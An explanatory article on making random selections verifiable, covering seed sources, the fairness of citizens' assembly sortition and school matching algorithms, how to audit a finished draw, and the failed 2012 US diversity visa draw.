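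If the source of the seed has not been fixed, he can call Friday's roll a rehearsal and roll again. A second roll of 60 would not help applicant 5, but 42 of the 100 possible seeds would, so a few more rolls would probably produce one of them. The list, the rule and the source of the seed must therefore all be final before the seed is generated.

This also applies to honest corrections. *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit*, an Educated Guesswork blog post that designs a draw for tax audits, points out that someone who notices an error early could wait for the result before deciding whether to report it.

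The toy rule has another defect, which is hard to see without checking every seed. Each applicant should win with 40 of the 100 seeds, but applicant 2 wins with 45 and applicant 3 with only 30. Simple arithmetic leaves patterns like this, so real draws apply a cryptographic hash function to the seed and each applicant's label together, and use the fingerprint it produces as the key. The fingerprints have no usable pattern, so no application number gives a better chance than another.

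### Dice and balls in public

The oldest way to get a seed is to roll dice or draw balls in front of an audience. People have to trust whoever supplies and handles the equipment. Kroll and colleagues mention weighted dice, and balls chilled in a freezer so that an accomplice can pick them by touch. In 1980 the announcer of a Pennsylvania lottery game and his accomplices weighted every ball except those numbered 4 and 6, which left only eight likely results. The draw produced 666, and unusual betting patterns exposed the plot. A draw can also favour some people without any fraud if nobody mixes the balls properly, as in the Vietnam draft lottery.

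It helps to let several people bring their own dice, including people who expect to lose. An audience should also watch in person, or at least live, because the organizers could record several draws and release only the one they prefer.

The dice must be able to produce enough different seeds. With one six-sided die, an official can compute all six possible outcomes of the draw before the roll. If his favourite has a 1 in 10 chance, about one in a million ways of ordering the list would make the favourite win whatever the die shows, and a computer could quickly find one. There are about 22 million billion ways to choose ten people from 200, and producing that many seeds takes at least 22 dice. Fifty dice give a comfortable margin and take only a few minutes to roll and write down.

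### A sealed number combined with public dice

Sometimes nobody outside the authority should know the result immediately. If travellers could use a public seed to work out who would be searched at an airport that day, a smuggler who was due to be searched could stay at home.

A commitment solves part of this problem. The authority picks a secret number, joins it to a long random string called a mask, and publishes the hash of the two. Later it reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that neither has changed. Like the secret codes in a Merkle tree, the mask stops outsiders from finding a short secret by trying every possibility.

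Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* quotes computer scientist Ed Felten's design, which uses a commitment for airport searches.

1. Before the checkpoint opens, the security agency picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it.
2. Officials then roll dice in public to produce a second number.
3. The agency adds the two numbers to get the day's key.
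4. When a traveller gives her name, a fixed public formula combines it with the key and determines whether officers search her.
5. At the end of the day the agency reveals its secret number. She can now compute the key, apply the formula to her name and check the decision.

The agency cannot target a particular traveller because it chose its secret number before the dice landed, and she cannot predict the decision because she does not know that number. But the formula must be public before the draw, or the agency could write one that always selects certain surnames. The dice must also produce many possible values, or the agency could find a secret number that gets a particular traveller searched whatever the dice show. With a single die and a search rate of 10 percent, about one number in a million would do this.

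Felten's method protects travellers from unfair searches better than it protects the public from corrupt staff. The staff know the key all day, so one of them could warn a smuggler. An officer could also decline to search a friend whom the formula had selected, and the friend would have no reason to complain.

The agency could also refuse to reveal its number. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body might punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing information. In a lottery for a scarce good, the rules should not just allow another draw after a refusal. Most such lotteries don't need a secret number, because nobody can misuse the result once entries have closed.

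### Seeds from future public events

An authority can also use a number that others will publish later. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, draws ten volunteers by lot for the committee that nominates its leaders. Its procedure, set out in a 2004 document called RFC 3797, takes the seed from sources such as lottery results or the last digits of stock prices.

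Thomson (2023), in *A Verifiable Random Selection Process*, proposed an alternative. The draft has since expired, but it sets out the steps clearly.

1. A facilitator publishes the list, with a unique label for each person.
2. The facilitator names three or four lotteries, the dates of their draws, and the exact way to write the results as text.
3. The facilitator picks a secret, hashes it, hashes the result, and so on a set number of times, and publishes only the last value.
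4. After the lotteries have taken place, the facilitator reveals the second-to-last value. Anyone can hash it once and check that it gives the published one.
5. Software combines this value with the lottery results and computes a number for each label.
6. The people with the lowest numbers are selected.

The chain of hashes lets the facilitator replace a selected person who is unavailable without waiting for more lottery draws. He reveals the value one step further back in the chain, which produces a new random order. But he knows in advance who the replacement will be, and if he prefers that person, he might not try very hard to reach the one originally selected. Thomson acknowledges this weakness and suggests repeating the whole process with fresh lottery results if people doubt the facilitator's impartiality. Taking the next person in the original order has a similar weakness, but everyone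 can see who would benefit.

Each lottery typically has more than a million possible results, so three provide about a billion billion combinations. After the Tipton case, it would be unwise to rely on only one. It is also best to choose lotteries that have different operators and draw at about the same time. If the last draw took place hours after the other two, someone who could fix it would already know the other results and could choose the seed.

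Small ambiguities can cause disputes. "7-10-35" and "07 10 35" are the same lottery result but have different fingerprints, so they would produce different winners. A computer can also store the accented letter in "José" in two ways that look identical on the screen. Natural events must be described just as exactly. The organisers of one charity lottery chose data from a future earthquake, but seismologists sometimes revise their measurements, so a notice would have to specify whose figures count and at what time.

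### Numbers from rival parties

In a court case, parties who distrust each other can produce the seed together. Silva and colleagues designed such a protocol for drawing judges and jurors. The participants, who might be the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the court, each pick a secret number and publish a signed commitment to it. Once all the commitments are in, everyone reveals their numbers. The software adds the numbers, divides the total by the number of candidates and uses the remainder to pick one of the candidates.

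Suppose there are five candidate judges, numbered 0 to 4, and the parties reveal 3, 4 and 2. The total, 9, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so judge 4 gets the case. If the defence lawyer chose her number at random and kept it secret until the reveal, each judge had a 1 in 5 chance even if the other two parties agreed on their numbers, so she doesn't have to trust anyone else. If all the participants collude, they can fix the result and leave a record that looks honest, so the group should include opponents.

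Each commitment also covers the identifier of the draw and the list of candidates, so nobody can reuse it in another case. If a participant sends different commitments to different people, the signatures prove it. The protocol can also give a judge higher odds by listing that judge more than once.

The last person to reveal can see all the other numbers, work out the result, and refuse to reveal her own if she dislikes it. Kavousi, Wang and Jovanovic (2023), in *SoK: Public Randomness*, call this the last actor attack. Silva and colleagues say that their protocol can identify the person responsible but cannot stop her. One response they suggest is to exclude her and start again, but this gives her side a second draw. If a litigant wants one particular judge out of five, the chance of getting that judge rises from 20 to 36 percent. Three participants working together could force three restarts,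 raising the chance to 59 percent.

A court can deter withholding by disciplining the lawyer responsible. Educated Guesswork suggests using a few institutions, such as the government and large accounting firms, whose reputations would suffer badly if they withheld their numbers. A technical remedy is secret sharing, in which each participant gives encrypted pieces of her number to the others at the start. A large enough group can then reconstruct the number without her. According to Kavousi and colleagues, the main drawback is the amount of data participants must exchange.

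Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu (2026), in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, let players withhold their numbers but try to ensure that they gain nothing by it. Their lottery runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together by adding blocks of data. If a player does not reveal her number, the program uses her commitment instead. It then mixes in the hash of a block created only after the deadline for revealing. The last player can still choose between two seeds by revealing or withholding her number, but she cannot tell which is better for her.

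This moves some power to whoever produces that block, who may be able to leave out some players' numbers or influence the hash. The lottery's creator also must start the final calculation within 255 blocks of the deadline. Unless other people can start it too, a creator who dislikes the result could let the time run out.

Ferreira and colleagues simulated 10,000 lotteries with five players each and found no significant difference in how often each player won. Such a test can find programming errors, but it is not evidence that the system can withstand an attack, because nobody in the simulation was trying to cheat. Tipton's machines, for example, would probably have passed a similar test on almost any day of the year.

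### Delay functions

A verifiable delay function takes away the last contributor's advantage by making the result slow to compute. The calculation has a fixed number of steps, each using the result of the one before, so extra computers do not speed it up. Once someone has finished it, anyone can check the answer quickly.

The usual calculation is repeated squaring. A small example starts with 5, squares it, divides by 77 and keeps the remainder, then does the same with each new remainder. The first four results are 25, 9, 4 and 16. Real systems use enormous numbers and many more steps.

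Suppose contributors have ten minutes to submit their numbers, and the fastest known computer takes an hour to turn the combined numbers into a seed. The last contributor has to decide what to submit, or whether to submit anything, before she can know who would win. The safety margin matters because a secret machine ten times as fast would finish in six minutes, leaving her four minutes to choose her submission.

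Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can use a shortcut to work out that the hundredth result is 16 again, without doing all the squaring. In a real system, no one can be allowed to know the factors of the large number, including the people who set the system up. Most small authorities could not judge for themselves whether these conditions hold.

### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function gives an authority a secret key and a matching public key. When the authority applies the secret key to an input, it gets a random-looking output and a proof. Anyone with the public key can use the proof to confirm that the output is correct. Each input has only one valid output, so the authority cannot produce several outputs for the same input and choose among them.

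A court could use one key for thousands of case assignments, without a new commitment for each. It would have to publish the public key first. Otherwise, it could try keys until one gave the result it wanted. The input should also include a public number that appears after the case is filed. If the input were only the case number, a clerk who knew the secret key could compute which judge went with each number and give a friend's case a number that led to a favorable judge. Even with these precautions, the court learns the result before anyone else and could refuse to publish it.

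Educated Guesswork uses the same tool, a verifiable random function, to hide a list of taxpayers. If the tax authority published only commitments to their names, it could enter one person a thousand times with a different mask each time, and the entries would look unrelated to outsiders. A verifiable random function always gives the same output for the same name, so duplicates are visible. A taxpayer selected for audit receives the proof for her own entry and learns nothing about anyone else's. The authority can double the odds of selection for high earners by entering each of them twice, with a 1 or a 2 after the name. A taxpayer can object if the authority shows her a proof for a third entry.

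Outsiders cannot read the names, so they cannot use this method to detect that the authority left a friend off the list. Educated Guesswork offers no simple remedy and would leave the problem to internal controls.

### Randomness beacons

An authority that uses a beacon does not need to produce random numbers itself. It announces which future value it will use, then records that value when the beacon publishes it.

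The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a beacon that generates random values by measuring quantum effects in a laboratory. Users have to trust that NIST does not choose the values or show them to anyone early. Kroll and colleagues report that some people distrust the beacon because NIST once approved a random number generator in which the National Security Agency very likely had a back door.

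The University of Colorado Boulder launched another beacon with NIST in 2025. It measures pairs of entangled photons, whose results can be correlated in ways that would be impossible if they had been fixed beforehand. A statistical test of the measurements therefore gives physical evidence that the numbers were newly generated. The system links its records with hashes that separate institutions hold, so that later changes can be detected.

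The League of Entropy, a group of organisations, runs a beacon called drand. Its founding members include the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile, according to the technology news site Verdict. Each member holds part of a secret key, and a sufficiently large group of them must cooperate to produce each value. In effect, they jointly compute a verifiable random function whose input is the round number. The output is the same whichever members take part, so a member cannot change it by withholding her part. A large enough group of dishonest members could compute future values but not choose them.

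In 2023 drand published a value every 30 seconds, so the announcement has to name the exact round. An official who promised only to use "a value from Friday afternoon" could choose among the 600 values published between noon and five o'clock. If the person he favoured had a 1 percent chance of winning with any one value, there would be a 99.8 percent chance that at least one of the 600 made that person win.

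### Mixing several sources

Kroll and colleagues recommend combining several sources, so that anyone who trusts at least one source can accept the result. In their scheme, each applicant has a separate seed that combines a short random number the applicant writes on the form, a random value the authority committed to long before, and an identifier the authority cannot change, such as a social security number. They would add a value from a trusted outside source for greater assurance.

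The outside value should become known only after applications have closed. Otherwise, a corrupt official could tell a friend the authority's secret value, and the friend could try different personal numbers before applying until he found one that wins.

Kroll and colleagues also warn that if a program produces one sequence of random values and uses the next value for each case, an official can arrange the cases so that a favoured person gets a favourable value. The authority should fix the order of cases before the seed exists. Separate seeds are most useful when decisions happen one at a time, as at a border checkpoint. When everyone enters the same draw, a single seed is simpler and easier to check.

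### Choosing a method

The table compares the ways of producing the seed. Except in very small draws, people also need software to get from the seed to the list of winners.

| Method | Cost | Who could still interfere | Can a layperson check the seed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dice or balls | Low | Whoever supplies or handles the equipment | Yes, by watching |
| Sealed number plus public dice | Low | Staff who leak the secret or refuse to reveal it | Partly, since the seal needs software |
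| Future lottery results | Very low | Insiders at the lotteries | Yes, by looking up the results |
| Numbers from rival parties | Moderate, since all must take part on time | All parties together, or the last one by withholding | Partly, and each party knows its own number |
| Delay function | High | Anyone with a much faster machine or a secret shortcut | No |
| Verifiable random function | Moderate, with expert help | The key holder, by leaking or withholding results | No |
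| Beacon with one operator | Very low | The operator | Can look up the value, but not see how it arose |
| Beacon with many operators | Very low | A large group of operators, by predicting values | Can look up the value, but not check the proof unaided |

Small public bodies should usually use the results of two or three established lotteries. These cost nothing, anyone can look them up, and fixing them would be far harder than bribing a housing clerk. If many applicants distrust computers or are likely to attend, dice that they roll themselves may be better. Kroll and colleagues advise choosing the source that participants are most likely to trust, so it makes sense to ask them before deciding.

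There are two main exceptions. An inspectorate that has to keep its targets secret for a time needs a sealed number or a verifiable random function. A court whose litigants distrust it can let the opposing lawyers contribute numbers, penalize anyone who withholds one, and add an outside value that appears after the deadline. In either case, the body should use published software that outside experts have examined rather than write its own cryptography.

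At least a week before the draw, a town with 300 applicants for 20 flats, for example, should publish the fingerprint of the frozen list, the program and a notice that leaves staff nothing to decide later. The notice might say that the seed will consist of the main numbers from two named lotteries on Saturday 5 June, in ascending order, with two digits for each number and hyphens between them. It should also say which lottery comes first, which website is authoritative, and that if either lottery is not drawn by midnight, the town will use that lottery's next scheduled draw. Without this last rule, an official would have to choose a replacement for a cancelled lottery, and might already know the other lottery's numbers.

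## Turning the random number into a result under quotas and preferences

A fairly generated seed can still give people the wrong odds, because a program has to turn the seed into names, and a small mistake in that step favours the same people in every draw. The remainder error from the opening section is the simplest example. If a fair ten-sided die is used to choose among four people by the remainder after dividing the roll by 4, two of them win on three digits each and the other two on two digits each, so their chances are 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent instead of 25 percent each.

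### From a number to a name

The simplest correction is to ignore an 8 or a 9 and roll again, because the digits 0 to 7 divide evenly among four people. The organisers must say beforehand which digits they will ignore. Otherwise, an official could declare an inconvenient roll invalid.

The error shrinks as the range of possible numbers grows. If 300 applicants share the numbers 000 to 999, each of the first hundred wins on four numbers and each of the others on three, so the first hundred are a third more likely to win. With a random number of 64 binary digits, the difference is about one part in 60 million billion, which is negligible. Remainders mainly matter in physical draws and in programs that use a small range of numbers.

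A careless shuffle has a similar fault. One common version swaps each name in turn with the name at a random position anywhere in the list. With three names, it has 27 equally likely paths but only six possible orders, and 27 is not divisible by 6, so the orders cannot all be equally likely. The person who starts second comes first 37 percent of the time, and the person who starts third only 30 percent. The correct version swaps only among positions it has not yet settled.

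The program avoids these problems if it sorts everyone by a keyed hash, which is the hash of the seed combined with the applicant's label. An applicant can compute her own hash without running the rest of the program. If someone withdraws, everyone below moves up one place and the order otherwise stays the same, whereas removing a name before a shuffle can rearrange everybody.

### Equal chances for people, unequal chances for groups

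When a draw selects several people together, giving each person an equal chance is not enough. Blue (2000), in *Fair Selection of Jury Panels From Jury Pools*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of choosing two jurors from Chris, Dale, Lee and Pat. If a coin toss selects either Chris and Dale or Lee and Pat, each person has a 50 percent chance of serving, but the other four of the six possible pairs can never be chosen. If Chris and Dale trust the police and Lee and Pat do not, the coin toss always produces a pair who agree. A draw in which all six pairs were equally likely would do so a third of the time.

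Blue wrote a jury selection program for the administrative office of the federal courts in 1994. It went down the list and decided on each name in turn, adjusting the odds for the number of places and names left. In his later tests, it gave individuals equal chances but failed the stricter test, which requires every possible group to be equally likely. There are 4,060 ways to choose three people from 30, so in 4,060,000 draws each group should have come up about 1,000 times. By Blue's figures, the typical group was off by about 26 percent, whereas chance alone would produce a deviation of about 3 percent. A single shuffle did much better but still failed, and shuffling three times removed the visible pattern.

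The methods were sound, but small regularities in the pseudorandom generator caused problems, and an ordinary check of individual odds did not reveal them. Blue claims success for the repeated shuffle only when the numbers are small. That limit is justified because his program accepts about 2.1 billion seeds, while there are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 people from 50. At most one group in 59,000 can therefore come up, however often the program shuffles. A much longer seed and a cryptographic hash function solve this for practical purposes.

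### Why quotas rule out equal chances

In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen residents meet for several days, hear evidence and recommend policy. Organisers cannot compel anyone to attend, so they invite thousands of people at random and choose the panel from those who volunteer. Because some groups volunteer much more readily than others, organisers set quotas, usually for age, sex, region and education, and sometimes for opinions.

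*Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) describes a climate assembly of 100 people. In the population, 18 percent are not very concerned about climate change, so the organisers require between 16 and 20 members from this group. But the group makes up only 5 percent of the pool of volunteers. If the pool has 1,000 people, the 50 unconcerned volunteers share at least 16 seats, so their average chance of selection is at least 32 percent. The other 950 share at most 84 seats, so their average chance is less than 9 percent. A simple draw would give everyone a 10 percent chance, but it would usually seat about five unconcerned people and break the quota.

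The unequal odds are defensible only at the level of groups, where they offset unequal willingness to volunteer. An unconcerned person who volunteers is more likely to be selected because others like her are reluctant to volunteer.

With several overlapping quotas, even finding a valid panel can be hard, and the number of possible panels is enormous. For 100 people chosen from 1,000, it has 140 digits. Older programs searched for any valid panel with some randomness in the search, which left some volunteers with almost no chance of being chosen. Newer programs build a set of valid panels, adding another as long as it would make people's chances more equal, and then set the probability of drawing each one. A volunteer's chance of being chosen is the total probability of the panels that include her.

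"As equal as possible" has several meanings. The most widely used rule, called leximin, makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Another rule maximises the geometric mean of everyone's chances. A third keeps the highest chance as low as possible, often by giving some volunteers no chance.

The selection happens inside a computer, and assemblies have reason to worry that people will distrust it. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia note that an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections in 2017 and 2018. Opponents of the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether the whole assembly was biased.

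### Publishing a thousand panels

Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, separate the difficult computation from the random choice.

1. The software works out how often each valid panel should come up to make the volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow.
2. It turns these frequencies into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999. A panel that should come up more often can appear several times.
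3. The organisers publish the list, with a code in place of each name.
4. Each volunteer counts the panels that include her code. If there are 83, her chance is 8.3 percent.
5. The organisers draw three digits in public from lottery machines, and the panel with that number serves.

A list of possible panels may not preserve each volunteer's intended chance exactly, but a longer list can come closer. For example, three men and one woman volunteer for a panel that must have one man and one woman. The woman is certain of a seat, and each man should have a one-in-three chance. A list of ten panels cannot be divided evenly among three men, so one man has a 40 percent chance and the others have 30 percent each. With 1,000 panels, the chances are 33.4, 33.3 and 33.3 percent.

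The same rounding happens in real pools, where each panel affects many people at once. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia prove that a list of *m* panels with *k* members each can keep everyone's chance within *k*/*m* of its target. For 100 members and 1,000 panels, that is 10 percentage points, which would still allow a 5 percent chance to fall to zero. Adding a fourth digit allows 10,000 panels and reduces the bound to one point. A second bound depends on how many different combinations of characteristics occur in the pool, and it was tighter in 10 of the 11 real pools they studied. They also prove that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than some fixed multiple of √*k*/*m*.

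The actual losses were much smaller than the guarantees allowed. With lists of 1,000 panels, the best method lowered the smallest chance of selection by at most 0.21 percentage points in any of the 11 pools, and two simpler methods lowered it by up to 0.66 and 0.91 points. These results include a pool with more volunteers than the list had panels. Fairness therefore gives organisers little reason to refuse a public draw.

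The list proves each volunteer's odds, but not that those odds are the fairest available. Quotas often force certain people onto nearly every panel, and Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia acknowledge that onlookers cannot tell these people from ones the organisers favoured. An organiser could also compute many lists and publish the one with the most panels that include a friend. Nobody would notice if this raised the friend's chance from 11 to 12 percent. The organisers should therefore fix the quotas and the program before they see the pool, and take any seed used to compute the list from an outside source. An inspector with the volunteers' data can then reproduce the list.

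*Fairness in Resource Allocation and Slowed-down Dependent Rounding* (Harris, Pensyl and colleagues, 2017) also proposes this idea for other decisions, such as where to put health facilities. It suggests running a randomised program many times, publishing every solution, and letting a trusted public lottery choose one. People could then check how many of the solutions were good for them without having to trust the program.

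Organisers of a 2020 assembly in Michigan drew its panel at random from a list of 1,000 panels that came close to the fairest possible odds. For the German parliament's assembly on nutrition, officials drew 82 municipalities by lot and invited 19,327 of their residents, according to *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* (2023). An algorithm then put together several possible assemblies, and the parliament's president publicly drew the final one, with 160 members, as the Bundestag's *Random sampling* explains. The audience could see this last choice being made, but a public draw does not show whether officials invited people honestly. People Powered's *Panelot random selection algorithm* reports that more than 40 assemblies have used Panelot, a free system that computes such lists of panels.

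### Volunteers who misreport themselves

Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie. In the climate example, a worried volunteer who claims to be unconcerned raises her chance of selection from under 9 percent to about 31 percent. Nobody can check her claim against an official record, because it is about an opinion. If she is selected, she also takes a seat meant for someone who disagrees with her.

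*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) explains that leximin makes the problem worse because it raises the lowest chances without regard to the highest. A person who claims the right combination of rare characteristics can therefore become certain of selection. The paper's alternative, Goldilocks, minimises the sum of two ratios: the highest chance divided by the average, and the average divided by the lowest. If the average is 10 percent, chances ranging from 5 to 40 percent score 4 + 2 = 6, while chances ranging from 6 to 100 percent score 10 + 1.7 = 11.7. Goldilocks therefore selects the first range, although its lowest chance is slightly lower.

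In seven of nine real pools, Goldilocks came within 10 percent of both the best possible lowest chance and the best possible highest chance. In the hardest pool, the highest chance was 3.5 times the best possible under leximin and 1.38 times under Goldilocks, but Goldilocks reached only 70 percent of the best possible lowest chance. Converting the results into 1,000 panels changed them very little. When Baharav and Flanigan simulated larger pools by duplicating the volunteers, the amount a liar could gain fell under Goldilocks but not under a close relative of leximin. Practitioners told them that people who misreport usually do so alone and tend to claim membership of marginalised groups. Organisers can therefore reduce the temptation to misreport by recruiting more volunteers and avoiding quotas on things they cannot verify.

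### Drawing from every valid panel

A list of panels can have the same defect as Blue's coin toss, in that two volunteers may each have a fair chance of selection but appear only together, or never together. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) address this by making every valid panel equally likely. Their method is equivalent to drawing the right number of volunteers at random, checking the quotas, and starting again if the panel breaks one. Actually redrawing until a panel passed would take far too long, so their program counts valid panels in a way that lets it skip most of the failures. It produced a panel for 78 of 86 real pools within 20 minutes.

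They hid one set of quotas, such as those for age, and measured how often the panels still met them. The older algorithms often had no chance of doing so, because none of the panels they used met the hidden quotas. Drawing from every valid panel met them more often and produced panels with more varied combinations of characteristics. It also made individuals' chances of selection less equal, as these results from 47 pools show.

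| Method | Lowest chance, average pool | Lowest chance, median pool | Highest chance, average pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older search program | 2.1% | 0.1% | 87.6% |
| Every valid panel equally likely | 3.4% | 0.8% | 90.9% |
| Leximin | 8.0% | 5.2% | 97.5% |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 5.0% | 95.8% |

If an assembly should represent groups nobody thought to protect, varied panels may justify giving some volunteers a very low chance of selection. But a volunteer with a chance below 1 percent can fairly ask why she should accept it when another method would give her 5 percent. A second version of the program is designed to combine varied panels with fairer chances. It takes target chances from leximin or Goldilocks and randomises as much as those targets allow. It is slower, and with leximin's targets it finished on only 48 of the 86 pools.

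Public draws are also harder. The program can fill a list by sampling panels, but the number of listed panels that include each person then varies by chance. For a pool of 1,000 people and a list of 10,000 panels, de Azevedo and Gölz can guarantee with 99 percent confidence only that everyone's chance of being drawn from the list is within 2.5 percentage points of the intended chance. The typical error for someone with a 1 percent chance is much smaller, about 0.1 percentage points.

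Whichever method the organisers use, some panel members will drop out. Taking the next name on a list could break a quota, and letting staff pick a substitute would bring back the discretion the draw removed. Organisers can choose alternates in advance, using estimates of who is likely to leave. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes selecting a panel that can lose some members and still be representative. Either way, organisers have to publish the replacement rule before the draw.

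### One lottery number in a school match

School assignment also takes families' preferences into account. Many systems use deferred acceptance, a matching method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Families rank schools, and each school has priority groups, such as children with a sibling there. A random lottery number breaks ties within a group.

1. The program enters each child for the family's first choice.
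2. At each school it sorts the children by priority group and then by lottery number. It provisionally places as many as there are seats and rejects the rest.
3. It enters each rejected child for the next school on the family's list.
4. It sorts the newcomers together with the children already holding places, and a newcomer can displace one of them.
5. When no rejected child has another school to try, the places become final.

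The authority can give each child one number for all schools or a separate number for each school. Suppose Hill and Lake have one seat each and no priority groups. Dora and Farid prefer Hill, and Emil prefers Lake. With separate numbers, the order might be Emil, Farid, Dora at Hill and Dora, Emil, Farid at Lake. Farid beats Dora at Hill, so Dora tries Lake and displaces Emil. Emil then tries Hill and displaces Farid, who tries Lake and fails. Emil ends up at Hill and Dora at Lake, and each would rather have the other's place. But if they swapped, Farid could complain that he had a better number at Hill than Dora.

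The table gives each child's chances over all possible lottery numbers, in percent.

| Child | Result | One number for both schools | A number for each school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | First choice | 67 | 50 |
| Emil | Second choice | 0 | 17 |
| Emil | No place | 33 | 33 |
| Dora or Farid | First choice | 50 | 42 |
| Dora or Farid | Second choice | 17 | 25 |
| Dora or Farid | No place | 33 | 33 |

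With one number, more children in this example get their first choice, and no two children ever want to swap places. Parents may still dislike it, because a child with the last number loses every tie. Separate numbers give that child a new draw at each school, but they add no seats, and in this example every child's risk of having no place is the same under both rules. A single number is the better rule here, though an authority should test both on its own past applications before deciding.

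### Why a bad number may not explain a rejection

The lottery number matters only when it breaks a tie. If a school has 30 seats and 30 applicants have siblings there, a child without a sibling will be rejected even with the best number in the city. If only 20 applicants have siblings, ten seats remain, and the tenth-best number among the other children becomes the cut-off. That cut-off depends on how many families wanted the school and how many of their children got in somewhere they liked better, so the number needed for a place can change from year to year.

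Families can check a rejection if the authority publishes each full school's cut-off, meaning the last priority group admitted and the worst lottery number admitted from that group. A child who meets a school's cut-off should get that school or one she ranked higher. Parents need their child's number to check this, and access to those numbers has been an issue in New York, as a later section describes. The check does not show whether the numbers were random. An auditor still has to rerun the whole match, because sometimes more than one assignment would pass the check for every child.

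### What an outsider needs

The table sets out what a checker needs under each rule, in addition to evidence of where the seed came from.

| Rule | To recompute the result | To recompute the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder with redraws | The numbered list, every number drawn, and the rule for discarding | The list and the rule |
| Keyed sort, equal odds | The labels, the seed, the hash function, the exact text format and the number of places | The number of labels and the number of places |
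| Published list of panels | The list and the digits drawn | The list, plus the quotas, coded volunteer data and program to check that the odds are as equal as possible |
| Every valid panel equally likely | The quotas, coded volunteer data, program and seed | The same data and many simulated draws |
| School matching | The seats, priorities, family rankings, lottery numbers and program | The same data and many simulated matches with new numbers |

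Simulation is accurate enough for the last two rules. After 10,000 runs, an estimate of a 30 percent chance is usually within one percentage point of the true value. Privacy is the harder problem, because codes do not hide everyone's identity. Neighbours may recognise the only farmer under 30 in a village from her age, job and region, or a family from its unusual ranking of schools. For these two rules, the authority should publish the program, the quotas or cut-offs, and a fingerprint of the full data, and give the data itself to an independent inspector.

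## Checking a finished draw

A checker can test a finished draw by repeating the calculation from the frozen list, the rule and the seed, and seeing whether she gets the same winners. If the operator kept no seed or drew capsules from a bowl, she can instead compare many results with the stated odds. This comparison can't expose one false winner among millions of entries, as recomputing can, but it can reveal a fault in a program or a bowl that everyone believed to be sound.

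### Recomputing the result

Suppose the town in the earlier example, with 300 applicants for 20 flats, has sorted the applicants by keyed hash. A checker would take these steps.

1. Compute the fingerprint of the list and compare it with the one the town published before the draw.
2. Look up the source of the seed independently, and write the seed in the format that the town's notice laid down.
3. Compute each applicant's hash, sort the hashes, and mark the first 20.
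4. Compare these names with the announced winners, and account for every replacement.

If everything matches, the announced names follow from that list, rule and seed. The checker still needs separate evidence that the list was right and that nobody tried other seeds first.

A mismatch does not prove fraud, and *Accountable Algorithms* gives two innocent causes. The same line of code can behave differently under another version of the software it relies on. Programmers have also long used the time of day as a seed, so nobody can repeat the run unless the time was recorded. An authority can prevent many disputes by publishing a practice list, a practice seed and the order they should produce, so that checkers can test their own programs first.

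The checker should use a program that someone other than the operator wrote from the published rule, because rerunning the operator's program would repeat any mistakes in it. Even a careful reading of the operator's code can miss serious flaws. Kroll and colleagues mention Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in widely used internet software, which went unnoticed for two years although anyone could read the code.

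### The 2012 diversity visa draw

The US diversity visa draw for 2012 failed because of a programming error that the State Department's tests missed. The department accepted entries from 5 October to 3 November 2010. The rules required it to number the entries in each region, put the numbers in random order by computer, and select from the top.

A commercial statistics program had done the random ordering successfully for years. In November 2010, managers of the State Department's consular computer systems decided to stop using it and asked a contractor to write a replacement, according to the department's Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011).

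The replacement did no random ordering. As the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012) explains, it selected entries in the order of their original numbers, which was almost the order of arrival. When entries arrived very fast, the database sometimes left gaps on the hard drives and filled them later with newer entries, which gave a few late applicants early numbers. These applicants made up the 2 percent of winners who had not applied on the first two days.

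The contractor's tests checked only that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct. A program that skipped the random step would pass both tests. One company wrote, tested and ran the program. Neither the department's independent testing team nor the Visa Office took part. The contractor responsible for the old program was still preparing to run it and learned of the change only when the draw was due.

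The department posted the results on 1 May 2011. Applicants soon complained that almost all the winners had entered on 5 or 6 October, and the department closed the website on 5 May. By then 1,962,931 people had looked up their results and 22,316 had learned that they had won, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Smirnov v. Clinton*. The department voided the results and announced a new draw from the original entries.

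The inspector general's memorandum states that the program "selected 98 percent of the applicants from the first two dates", which could mean that nearly everyone who applied on those days won. According to the appeals court, 98 percent of the *winning* entries came from those days. The first reading is also implausible because the court put the total at almost 15 million entries, so two average days would have brought about a million, ten times the number of winners. (The district court gave a total of over 19 million, which may include family members.) The program also picked several people from the same families, probably because relatives had entered one after another.

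Some of the 22,316 had acted on the news by quitting jobs, selling land, or marrying so that a partner could come too. Thirty-six people sued on behalf of the whole group, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After 'painful' blunder, green card lottery results released today*. Judge Amy Berman Jackson dismissed the case on 14 July 2011. She was sympathetic, but the law required a random selection, and the millions of other applicants had followed the rules too. The department posted the new results the next day. At average odds of about 1 in 150, about 150 of the 22,316 could expect to win again.

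The plaintiffs appealed, arguing that the department's explanation could not be right because some winners had entered on 6 October, when they estimated that those winners' regional quota should have filled up on the 5th. The appeals court called this "little more than guesswork" and noted that the gaps in the database could explain the discrepancy. The plaintiffs also argued that the government should have to stand by its announcement because its own carelessness had caused the error. In July 2012 the court ruled that the law required deliberate misconduct, not just carelessness, and added that restoring the first result would be at least as unfair to the winners of the second.

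When the inspector general's staff did their review in the summer of 2011, the computer office had written no account of what went wrong and had no plan for the next year's draw. Its managers also said they did not know which office was responsible for the program.

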